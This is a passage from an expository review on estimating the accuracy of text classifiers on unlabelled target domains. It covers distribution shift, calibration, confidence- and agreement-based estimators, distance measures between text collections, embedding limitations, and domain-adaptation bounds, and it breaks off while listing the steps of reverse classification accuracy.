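# Estimating the accuracy of language models on new kinds of text without labels

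## The problem and what any solution must assume

Label-free accuracy estimation is the task of predicting how often a model gives the right answer on a collection of texts when nobody has labelled the right answers. It is useful because people often train a language model on one kind of text and then use it on another, where its accuracy may be much lower. Researchers also call the task unsupervised accuracy estimation or AutoEval, short for automatic model evaluation, a name Deng and Zheng (2020) coined in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* They and most of those who followed them worked on images, and the methods now used on text come largely from that work.

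Suppose a bookseller trains a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, on book reviews that people have labelled by hand. The classifier is right on 92% of the labelled book reviews kept out of training. Another company then runs it on restaurant reviews and wants to know its accuracy there, which is the share of reviews where the classifier's answer matches the true label. The labelled kind of text, here book reviews, is called the source domain, and the unlabelled kind, here restaurant reviews, is called the target domain. The company has the classifier, which it doesn't change, the labelled book reviews, and a set of unlabelled restaurant reviews.

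The obvious way to measure accuracy on restaurant reviews is to label some of them. With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and that is the benchmark for any label-free method. But labels are not always available. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) describes models whose right answers arrive only after a long delay, or never. And a company whose model handles fifty kinds of text would need fifty labelled samples, then new ones whenever the texts change.

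The same three ingredients define a better-known problem, unsupervised domain adaptation. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) compares the two problems. Adaptation changes the classifier to make it more accurate on restaurant reviews, while estimation measures how accurate the existing classifier is on them. Succeeding at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, an engineer could raise accuracy from 70% to 78% without knowing either number.

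### Three ways in which a domain can differ

A domain is a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over texts x and labels y. We can factor it as p(y | x) p(x), the labelling rule times the mix of texts, or as p(x | y) p(y), the texts that go with each label times the mix of labels. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes, and Kivimäki and colleagues define them along these lines.

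Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts p(x) changes but the labelling rule p(y | x) does not. For example, restaurant reviews cover waiters and portions while book reviews cover plots and prose, but a given text would get the same label in either setting.

Label shift changes the proportions of the labels, p(y), while the distribution of texts within each label stays the same. For example, a second bookshop with weaker titles might get 50% positive reviews instead of 80%, though its happy and unhappy customers write just like those at the first shop. A classifier that is right on 95% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones would be 92% accurate at the first shop and 87.5% accurate at the second.

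Concept shift is a change in the rule that determines a text's label. For example, "it kept me up all night" is praise in a review of a thriller but a complaint in a review of a restaurant. The amount of concept shift depends partly on how much context the classifier sees. If the inputs are "the last chapter kept me up all night" and "the oysters kept me up all night", the texts themselves differ, so the same difference between domains counts as covariate shift. Concept shift is therefore a greater risk with short texts that lack context.

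Moving from text about books to text about restaurants mixes all of these kinds of shift, so an estimator has to assume one of them. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions because they are intuitive and easy to compute with. Neither reason is evidence that the assumptions hold. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual choice for accuracy estimation as covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes and p(y | x) is the same in both domains.

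### Why no method works without an assumption

Suppose two cities have word-for-word identical restaurant reviews, but every review that counts as positive in city A counts as negative in city B, and vice versa. A classifier that is 90% accurate in A is then 10% accurate in B. An estimator receives the same classifier, labelled book reviews and unlabelled restaurant reviews in both cities, so it must return the same estimate for both. Because the true accuracies are 80 points apart, that estimate is wrong by at least 40 points in at least one city. An estimate of 50% has the smallest worst-case error, since it is wrong by exactly 40 points in both. Collecting more unlabelled reviews does not help, and neither does randomizing the estimator, because its average error is still at least 40 points in one of the cities.

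The argument also holds when the labels are not opposite. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) shows that, without assumptions about the classifier, the available data determine its target accuracy if and only if they determine a unique labelling rule p(y | x) for the target. If the rule and the texts are known, the accuracy of any classifier can be calculated. If two different rules fit the data, they give different probabilities to some label for some texts. A classifier that picks that label for those texts will have a different accuracy under each rule, and the data cannot show which accuracy is correct. The paper concludes that no estimator can work under every kind of shift.

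Covariate shift shows how an assumption can make estimation possible. If the labelling rule is the same for book and restaurant reviews, importance weighting can use labelled book reviews to estimate accuracy on restaurant reviews. Each labelled source text gets a weight equal to its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. A type of review three times as common among restaurant reviews as among book reviews then counts three times, and the weighted accuracy on the source estimates the accuracy on the target. The method can only reweight what the source contains, which is a serious limitation for text. If no book review complains about a slow waiter, weighting cannot account for such complaints. Whole reviews almost never recur word for word, so in practice the analyst also has to assume that similar texts have similar labels, and to choose a measure of similarity.

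Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, start from a weaker premise. They too call estimation ill-posed when the target can differ arbitrarily from the source, but in place of a particular kind of shift they assume only that some single model would do reasonably well on both domains. They use a standard bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which in words is:

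|target error − source error| ≤ discrepancy + λ

The discrepancy is the largest change, from one domain to the other, in how often any two models of the chosen type disagree. Unlabelled texts are enough to study it. λ is the smallest combined error, on source plus target, that any one model of that type can reach. If city A is the source and city B is the target, the discrepancy is zero because the texts are identical. But a model that is wrong on a share e of the reviews in A is wrong on 1 − e of them in B, so λ equals 1 and the bound permits a gap of up to 100 points. Amoukou and colleagues write that no reweighting method can be expected to give accurate estimates when λ is large. Computing λ requires target labels, so a user without them cannot check the assumption that makes the estimate trustworthy, which is that λ is small.

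### Confidence and calibration

Many estimators rely on the classifier's probabilities. A neural classifier computes a score z, called a logit, for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of label k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j. With logits of 2 for positive and 0 for negative, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier predicts "positive", and its confidence is the larger probability, 0.88.

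It is tempting to read this as an 88% chance of being right. A model for which that reading is correct at every level of confidence is calibrated: as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. They measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

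ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose 60 of 100 reviews fall in a bin with mean confidence 95% and accuracy 85%, and the other 40 in a bin with mean confidence 65% and accuracy 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Over all 100 reviews, mean confidence is 83% and accuracy is 79%. These are only 4 points apart because the classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, so the differences partly cancel. The overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, but it can be much smaller.

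Guo and colleagues found ECEs of roughly 4 to 10% on most of their datasets, usually from overconfidence, and proposed a method called temperature scaling to reduce them. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T of 2 turns the logits 2 and 0 into 1 and 0 and lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. The highest logit stays the highest, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. They chose the T that made the labels of a held-out set most probable. The method cut the ECE from 8.02% to 4.11% on newsgroup posts in 20 categories, and from 6.63% to 1.84% on film reviews with two sentiment labels. On Reuters news, where the model was already well calibrated, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

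Those results depend on the held-out and test texts coming from the same distribution, which no longer holds in a new domain. A temperature chosen on book reviews calibrates the model's confidence on book reviews, but may not do so on other kinds of text. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. Kivimäki and colleagues accept this finding but think people generalize it too far, since it concerns softmax classifiers calibrated by temperature scaling and other methods might do better.

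If a model is calibrated on the target domain, its mean confidence there is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and the estimate converges to the true accuracy as the number of texts grows. This follows from the definition of calibration. Among texts with confidence s, a share s of the answers is right, so averaging over all confidences makes the expected confidence equal to the accuracy. The difficulty is checking that the model is calibrated, because verifying calibration on a new domain, such as restaurant reviews, requires labelled texts from that domain.

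### Four signals and what each takes for granted

Confidence is one of four kinds of signal that estimators use in place of the missing labels. Each kind requires its own version of the same assumption.

Practitioners use "discrepancy" broadly, for any measure of how far the target texts are from the source texts. It can be based on word counts, on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar ones lie close together), or on how easily a classifier can tell the two collections apart, as in the proxy A-distance. Estimating accuracy this way assumes that accuracy falls with distance, at a rate that can be learned beforehand. Deng and Zheng learned it from altered copies of labelled images. For everyday objects, they trained on 1,000 such sets, each with a new background and changes such as rotation or colour. Distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91. That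 is a strong correlation, but the sets were all made the same way, and there is no equally obvious way to alter a thousand reviews without changing their labels.

Confidence-based estimators assume that a given level of confidence means the same, or nearly the same, chance of being right in the source and target domains. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence on the target texts. Difference of confidences starts with the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence between source and target. Average thresholded confidence uses the share of target texts whose confidence is above a cut-off learned on labelled source data.

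Agreement between models is the share of target texts on which two or more separately trained models give the same answer. Using agreement to estimate accuracy assumes that models tend to make different mistakes. Two sentiment classifiers that both learned from book reviews to treat "predictable" as an insult may agree on the wrong label for a restaurant review that praises "predictably excellent" cooking. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that agreement can even rise under distribution shift while the predictions are consistently incorrect.

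The last signal comes from an error predictor, a second model that predicts whether the classifier's answer on each text is right. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, train or prompt such a model with examples of the classifier's past correct and incorrect answers. They then estimate accuracy as the share of answers the model predicts are right. This works to the extent that the classifier's mistakes on the new texts resemble its past ones.

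Li and colleagues think the root problem is that most estimators draw all their evidence from the model under test, whose biases grow just when one needs to detect them. They mix the classifier's predictions with those of a large, broadly trained outside model and use the mixture as stand-in labels. On image benchmarks the average error was 6.53 points, against 6.72 for the best existing method. Using an outside model seems sensible, but so far the gain is slight. It also doesn't solve the problem of the two cities, because distance, confidence, agreement, predicted errors and outside predictions are all computed from the texts and the models, which are the same in A and B.

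### How to score an estimator

To test an estimator, researchers pick target domains that have labels, hide the labels, and compare the estimates with the true accuracies. Four scores are common for this comparison, and each measures something different.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimate and truth, in percentage points. Percentage error divides each gap by the true accuracy, so a 5-point miss is an error of 5.6% when the truth is 90 and 10% when it is 50. R-squared is the share of the variation in true accuracy explained by a straight line fitted to the estimates. Spearman's rank correlation measures only how well the estimates order the domains, from 1 for a perfect order through 0 for no relation to −1 for a reversed order.

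An invented case shows how far apart these can be. One estimator is overconfident, and the other gives the same answer every time.

| Target domain | True accuracy | Overconfident estimator | Constant estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 90 | 97 | 75 |
| Hotels | 80 | 95 | 75 |
| Kitchenware | 70 | 93 | 75 |
| Software | 60 | 91 | 75 |
| MAE | | 19 | 10 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | undefined |

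The overconfident estimator ranks the domains in the correct order. Its R-squared is also 1, because the fitted line corrects for estimates that are too high and span too narrow a range. Yet its estimates are off by 19 points on average, nearly twice the error of an estimator that uses no information about the domains.

Something close to this happens with real classifiers. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, tested average confidence on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 19 types of corruption at five strengths. For a DenseNet network, the rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.984. In separate experiments with a DenseNet on the same benchmark, Garg and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 24.62 points for average confidence, and 8.51 after temperature scaling. The two studies may have used different trained networks, so the comparison is loose,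 but the results are consistent with confidence falling as the pictures get worse, though much more slowly than accuracy.

Which score matters depends on the decision. Rammouz and colleagues argue that the practical question is often how domains rank, such as which of fifteen will be hardest for the classifier and should be labelled first. The overconfident estimator in the table is ideal for that. The company with the restaurant reviews has only one target domain, so it has nothing to rank. If it will use the classifier only above 85% accuracy, it needs to know the level of accuracy. A good ranking can supply that level only after someone has labelled texts from several target domains and fitted a line from estimates to true accuracies, and the line must also hold for the next domain.

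Small test sets also make measured accuracy noisier. Kivimäki and colleagues criticize earlier work for testing estimators on sets of thousands of examples, when someone monitoring a model in use may have a few hundred at a time. If a classifier has a long-run accuracy of 80%, its measured accuracy on batches of 100 reviews will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An estimator that returned exactly 80% every time would still have a mean absolute error of about 3 points.

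## Why the distance between two collections of text is hard to measure

Estimators based on discrepancy require a number for the distance between two collections of text, such as restaurant reviews and book reviews. To calculate it, an analyst first has to represent the texts as numbers, and researchers call the chosen representation a feature space. Maaz and colleagues write that a suitable feature space is hard to find for language because common embedding methods are well known to suffer from sparsity and lose meaning. They make this claim while reviewing earlier work, and their own experiments, which concern confidence thresholds, do not test it. But other researchers have measured much of what it asserts. Sparsity is a shortage of text relative to the number of things to estimate, and modern embeddings have a similar shortage. The loss of meaning was severe in early embeddings and is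 milder in current ones.

### Rare words

The oldest feature space consists of word counts. *Diversity, Density, and Homogeneity* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic version, a vector with one entry for every item in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the vector for a single review is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. "The soup was cold" and "My broth arrived lukewarm" share no words, so their vectors don't overlap, while "The soup was cold" and "The prose was cold" share three words out of four.

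Adding up the counts over a whole collection fills in many of the zeros. Dividing by the total then gives word frequencies, p for one collection and q for the other. A standard distance between them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q), where H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

H is the entropy, which is larger when the frequencies are spread over more words, and (p + q)/2 describes an even mixture of the two collections. The divergence is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no words in common (*Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, 2020). Suppose one collection is half "good" and half "book", and the other is half "good" and half "soup". Each has an entropy of 1 and the mixture has an entropy of 1.5, so the divergence is 0.5. The divergence is also the average information, in bits, that one randomly drawn word gives about which collection it came from.

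The distance is hard to measure because analysts have only samples. Suppose a source uses 10,000 words, all equally often, and two people each draw 1,000 words from it at random. The chance that a given word in the first sample is missing from the second is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. The divergence between the samples is then about 0.9, close to the maximum, although the true distance is zero. With 100,000 words in each sample, the divergence is still about 0.04.

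*Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann, 2015) derives how fast the error in the estimated divergence shrinks as the samples grow. With a fixed vocabulary and large samples, doubling the amount of text halves the error. The error shrinks more slowly for natural language because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to r^(−γ), where γ is at least about 1. A few words such as "the" are very common, but many are so rare that new ones keep appearing however large the sample is. In a sample of N words, the number of different words grows as N^(1/γ), and the error shrinks only as N^(−1 + 1/γ). If γ were 1.5, halving the error would take eight times as much text.

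One remedy is to give rare words less weight. Gerlach and his co-authors studied a family of divergences that replace the entropy with (1 − Σ p_i^α)/(α − 1). Values of α near 1 give the ordinary version. At α = 2 the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N even for natural language, and they found this the most robust choice for tracking how English changed over two centuries. However, a word that appears in only one of the collections adds an amount proportional to p^α. At α = 2, a word that makes up 5% of a text therefore counts 250,000 times as much as one that makes up 0.01%, instead of 500 times as much. Altmann, Dias and Gerlach (2016), in *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts*, show that words in a specific range of frequencies dominate each version of the divergence, so the choice of α determines which words matter. The most common words are mostly ones like "the" and "and",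 which are the least useful for telling soup from prose.

Unequal sample sizes cause a separate problem, and they are common, as when years of labelled book reviews are compared with a week of restaurant reviews. The Jaccard distance, for example, is 1 minus the share of the combined vocabulary that appears in both collections. If vocabulary grows with the square root of length, a collection nine times as long has three times as many different words. At most a third of the combined vocabulary can then appear in both collections, so the distance is at least 2/3 even if both came from the same source. Shade and Altmann (2023) prove in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* that this lower limit depends only on the ratio of the lengths, so more text doesn't help unless it changes that ratio. In their simulations, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and embedding distances were robust to differences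 in length.

Their tests on books also show that word counts can work well when there is plenty of text. They took pairs of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and measured how often two books by the same author were closer than two books by different authors, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. They did the same for books that shared a subject or a period. Even the Jaccard distance reached 80% for authors, though only 63% for subjects and 60% for periods. The Jensen-Shannon divergence did well on all three tasks, and embeddings did better on shorter texts.

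### How much text embeddings need

An embedding replaces the long, sparse vector with a much shorter one in which most entries are non-zero. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, is a common source of embeddings. Its standard version computes a vector of 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word. Words with similar meanings, such as "soup" and "broth", can now be close together. Lai and colleagues average these vectors to get one for the whole text, e = (e_1 + … + e_l)/l, where l is the number of pieces. Each review becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a collection becomes a cloud of points.

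The Fréchet distance compares the centres and shapes of two clouds. If μ_S and μ_T are the mean embeddings of the source and target, and Σ_S and Σ_T are their covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates vary together, then

FD² = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Two collections with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 5 are therefore √(9 + 16) = 5 apart.

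The covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 free entries, and someone with 500 restaurant reviews has only 500 points from which to estimate them. The estimated matrix is singular because 500 points vary in at most 499 directions. It therefore has zero variance in at least 269 others, whatever the true variance is. The means are noisy too. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between the means of two samples of 500 texts from the same source is about 768 × 2/500 ≈ 3.1 on average. A real shift of 0.06 standard deviations in every coordinate would give about the same value.

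The Fréchet distance also ignores everything except means and covariances. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate, which measures how favourable a review is. In the first collection, half the reviews are at −1 and half at +1. In the second, three quarters are at 0, an eighth at −2 and an eighth at +2. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, even though the first collection contains only firm opinions and the second is mostly neutral.

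The maximum mean discrepancy can detect such differences. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two embeddings, such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), and compares similarity within the collections to similarity between them:

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(s, t)]

Here s and s′ are two random source texts, t and t′ are two random target texts, and E is the average. This distance doesn't require a covariance matrix, and an estimate that leaves out comparisons of a text with itself is zero on average when both collections come from the same distribution. But the analyst has to choose the width σ. If texts are typically 10 units apart, nearly every pair has a similarity of about zero with σ = 1 and about 0.995 with σ = 100. Either way the three averages almost cancel, so the distance is tiny even when the collections differ. A width around 10 is more sensitive,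 but the unlabelled text doesn't show which width makes the distance best match a fall in accuracy.

Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, tested how much text such distances need. They took two pairs of clearly different collections of short English utterances, such as banking questions and requests to assistants, and calculated eight distances from samples of 50 to 2,850 texts. Most of the distances came close to their value at 3,000 texts once the samples reached about 1,000. By the paper's robustness score, the Fréchet distance differed from that value by an average of 18% for one pair and 8% for the other, while a distance based on word counts differed by about 1% or less. This is a surprisingly good result for the older method, but there are two reasons for caution. The word-count distance used only the 5,000 most common words, which leaves out the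 many rarer ones. Sampling error is also a smaller share of the distance when the collections differ this much.

With unequal sample sizes, the Fréchet distance came out too large and a classifier-based distance similar to the proxy A-distance came out too small. An analyst who compares several target domains should therefore use the same number of texts from each, or the sample sizes will affect the ranking.

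Small samples were more useful for ranking distances than for measuring their size. For each of two pairs of collections, Kour and colleagues mixed the texts in 12 known proportions, with only 100 texts in each mixture. They then checked whether the distance between mixtures was larger when the proportions were further apart. The Fréchet distance gave the right order in 81% of comparisons for one pair and 90% for the other. The word-count distance was right in 85% and 94%.

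### What embeddings leave out

Averaging fixed word vectors discards word order. "The waiter ignored the guest" and "The guest ignored the waiter" contain the same words, so they have the same average. Early embeddings such as word2vec also gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared. "Novel" had one vector for both "a gripping novel" and "a novel way to cook beetroot", which made restaurant reviews look a little more like book reviews than they are. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, notes that such vectors can't deal with words that have several senses. BERT and later models compute each word's vector from the words around it, so the two uses of "novel" have different vectors, and changing the word order changes the average.

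*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) uses small, controlled edits to test how well 29 current embedding models preserve meaning. A program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph and generates a new sentence from it. Each test compares the original sentence with a paraphrase, which has the same meaning in different words, and with the edited sentence, which has a different meaning in nearly the same words. A model passes if the original's embedding is closer to the paraphrase's than to the edited sentence's.

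The models failed in 29% of cases when the edit was a negation and in 21% when it swapped two roles, as with the waiter and the guest. An average of fixed word vectors had the lowest overall score of the 29 models, 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the best, *sentence-t5-large*. Later embeddings therefore recover much of the meaning that Maaz et al. describe as lost.

Cao looked at negation alone, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and adding a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. For unrelated pairs, current embeddings put the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner 99% of the time, which is reasonable because a sentence and its negation are at least about the same thing. More worryingly, the negation was still closer about 23% of the time for pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent. For example, one model gave "Polar bear DNA may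 help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.82 to a close paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. Giving more weight to the coordinates that best separated paraphrases from negations improved the results considerably without any change to the models, so the embeddings do contain information about negation, but it has little influence on ordinary distances.

A newer test in *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It applies the same kinds of edits to English sentences, then compares the original and edited versions with a translation of the original. A model passes if it embeds the translation closer to the original than to the edited version, which would happen half the time by chance. Negation was the easiest edit to detect across 17 models and more than 275 languages. The table shows average failure rates, with the 2026 rates taken from the paper's 200-language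 set.

| Edit | Example | Li and colleagues, 29 models | Michail and colleagues, 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The soup was hot" → "The soup was not hot" | 29% | 16% |
| Opposite word | "The soup was hot" → "The soup was cold" | 31% | 20% |
| Swapped roles | "The waiter thanked the guest" → "The guest thanked the waiter" | 21% | 21% |
| More general word | "The soup was hot" → "The food was hot" | 9% | 21% |
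| Missing detail | "The guest ate the soup" → "The guest ate" | 10% | not tested |

The two columns measure different things. To pass the 2025 test, an embedding must reflect the difference in meaning more than the difference in wording, because the edited sentence shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. In the 2026 test the two English sentences are almost the same, so even a tiny effect of the word "not" is enough to pass. The 2026 result therefore doesn't show that negation now moves an embedding very far, and Michail and colleagues point out that their test doesn't measure the absolute size of similarities. The failures in the 2026 test also include poor handling of rare languages.

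Larger models have not solved the problem either. Qwen3-Embedding-8B passed 80% of the tests on average, while LaBSE, a much smaller and older model, passed 88%. Longer texts were also harder. On one of the sets, scores were 16% lower for paragraphs, the usual form of reviews, than for single sentences, even though the edit changed only one sentence.

This matters for accuracy estimation because topic affects these distances much more than negation does. Suppose diners write "not bad" and "couldn't fault it" far more often than readers do, and the sentiment classifier gets such phrases wrong. The phrases will lower its accuracy but hardly change the distance between the collections. The names of dishes will change the distance a lot, even though the classifier may handle them well.

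### One distance for every task and every model

Even with perfect embeddings, a distance calculated from the texts alone would be the same for every task, although accuracy may change by different amounts. Suppose a company trains two classifiers on book reviews in English and French, one to identify the language and one to identify the sentiment. On restaurant reviews, the first may be as accurate as before while the second loses ten points of accuracy, yet the distance between the two collections is the same for both. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, argues that a domain is best understood in the context of an application, and that the stable relation between text and label may involve only some features of the text. A general-purpose distance includes the other features too.

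The distance is also the same for every model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much models with the same design and training data can differ. They trained BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On new examples from MNLI, the collection used for training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

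They then tested the models on HANS, a set of simple sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption is right for many pairs, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The next table covers pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would be right on half of them.

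| Type of pair | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Any distance between the texts of MNLI and HANS is the same for all 100 models, and their source accuracy varied by only 1.2 points, so an estimator that uses only these two quantities gives nearly the same estimate for every model. On the swapped pairs, any single estimate must be wrong by at least 33 points for at least one model. An estimate of 19%, the mean, would have a typical error of 17 points (the standard deviation).

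This is an old result about an old model, on sentences that researchers designed to be difficult. Accuracy was also much more consistent on the other five main categories in HANS, so training runs probably differ less on restaurant reviews. But even small differences could matter to a company that wants an estimate within three points. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that relied on the shortcut and those that did better occupy separate basins, meaning separate regions of parameter settings with low training error. Analyzing the texts can't show which basin a given model is in.

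One could instead calculate a separate distance for each of the 100 models, using that model's own embeddings. But a classifier doesn't use all the information in its embeddings. With two labels and an ordinary final layer, its answer depends only on whether one weighted sum of the 768 numbers is above or below a cut-off. Moving every embedding 5 units in a direction that leaves this sum unchanged gives a squared Fréchet distance of 25 but changes no answers. Moving every embedding 1 unit in the direction that raises the sum fastest gives a squared distance of only 1, but changes the answer for every text that was less than 1 unit below the cut-off.

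## Sentiment and part-of-speech tagging: three kinds of signal compared

A crude measure of distance between texts can still be useful if accuracy falls as the distance grows. In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) ran an early systematic test of this on neural language models. They compared three kinds of signal: how easily a classifier can tell source texts from target texts, how far the model's confidence falls, and how well the model's own answers on target texts can train a second model. Most earlier attempts used hand-crafted features and shallow models, while Elsahar and Gallé used LSTMs, small networks that read a text one word at a time. LSTMs are now old too, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to current models, but the experiments show clearly how each signal can fail.

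### The bound behind discrepancy

The theoretical case for discrepancy rests on a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It is the source of the inequality that Amoukou and colleagues use. For a model h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Target error is at most the sum of source error, the discrepancy (half the divergence d_HΔH) and λ, the smallest combined error of any one model in H. H is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear classifiers. Suppose the two models in H whose disagreement rate changes most between domains disagree on 5% of book reviews and 25% of restaurant reviews. The discrepancy is then 20 points. With a source error of 8% and a λ of 6 points, the target error is at most 34%.

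To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the smallest combined error. On restaurant reviews, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most 20 percentage points higher on restaurant reviews than on book reviews. On book reviews, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The bound is therefore the sum of h's error rate on book reviews, h*'s combined error, and the 20 points.

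The bound is a poor estimate of target error even when every term is known, because errors of 9% and 34% would both satisfy it. Working from samples loosens it further by adding a term that grows with the flexibility of H. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory on Amazon reviews, with 1,600 word features and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. For 5,000 reviews and 95% certainty, the extra term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. Instead, they tested whether error rose with distance, as the theory suggests, and how best to weight source and target data in training when some target labels are available.

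The distance they actually calculated is based on a simpler quantity, the H-divergence, which considers one model at a time:

d_H(S, T) = 2 max |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|, over all h in H

A model that outputs 1 for 10% of book reviews and 90% of restaurant reviews gives a value of 1.6. Such a model tells the domains apart, so an analyst can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to do the same. The analyst labels every source text 0 and every target text 1, trains the classifier on some of them and measures its error e on the rest. The proxy A-distance (PAD) is 2(1 − 2e). An error of 10% gives 1.6 again, an error of 50% gives 0, and perfect separation gives 2. Elsahar and Gallé leave out the factor of 2, so their maximum is 1.

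The guarantee no longer holds when PAD replaces the divergence in the bound. PAD is too low if the trained classifier is not the best one in H, and the H-divergence is itself no larger than the divergence in the bound. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), by the same group, had already warned that the proxy gives no valid upper limit on target error. A given PAD value is also hard to interpret, because the scale from 0 to 2 has no threshold separating "similar" from "dissimilar", as *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out.

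### The same distance inside the model

A domain classifier that reads the full text can use any clue, including irrelevant ones. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of newsgroup posts, where a "To:" field reveals the domain but has little to do with finding names in the text. Their remedy, PAD*, measures the distance between source and target inside the model being tested. They train the sentiment model on the source, freeze it, and run source and target texts through it. The domain classifier receives only the output of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the model computes its answer. If the model has learned to discard information irrelevant to sentiment, the domain classifier can't use that information.

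A layer can also discard too much information. The 2006 paper shows this with a part-of-speech tagger, a model that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The tagger learned from 100 sentences of financial news and then labeled biomedical abstracts, using one of three representations of the words.

| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
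| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Projection learned from unlabelled text in both domains | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The domains look almost equally close under the two projections, yet the tagging errors with each differ by more than 34 points. The random projection mixes up both the information that separates the domains and the information that separates nouns from verbs. The poor fit of the tagger using that projection to its own training data would have revealed the problem, which is why the bound includes source error as well as distance. This danger is smaller in Elsahar and Gallé's experiments, where the sentiment models were right on 86 to 92% of source reviews and the taggers on 97 to 99% of source words.

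### Training backwards, and the fall in confidence

Reverse classification accuracy (RCA) replaces the missing labels with the model's own answers. In the running example, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier C on labelled book reviews.
2. Let C label the restaurant reviews.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design on the restaurant reviews, using C's answers as if they were correct.
4. Test both classifiers on labelled book reviews kept out of training, and subtract the new classifier's accuracy from C's.

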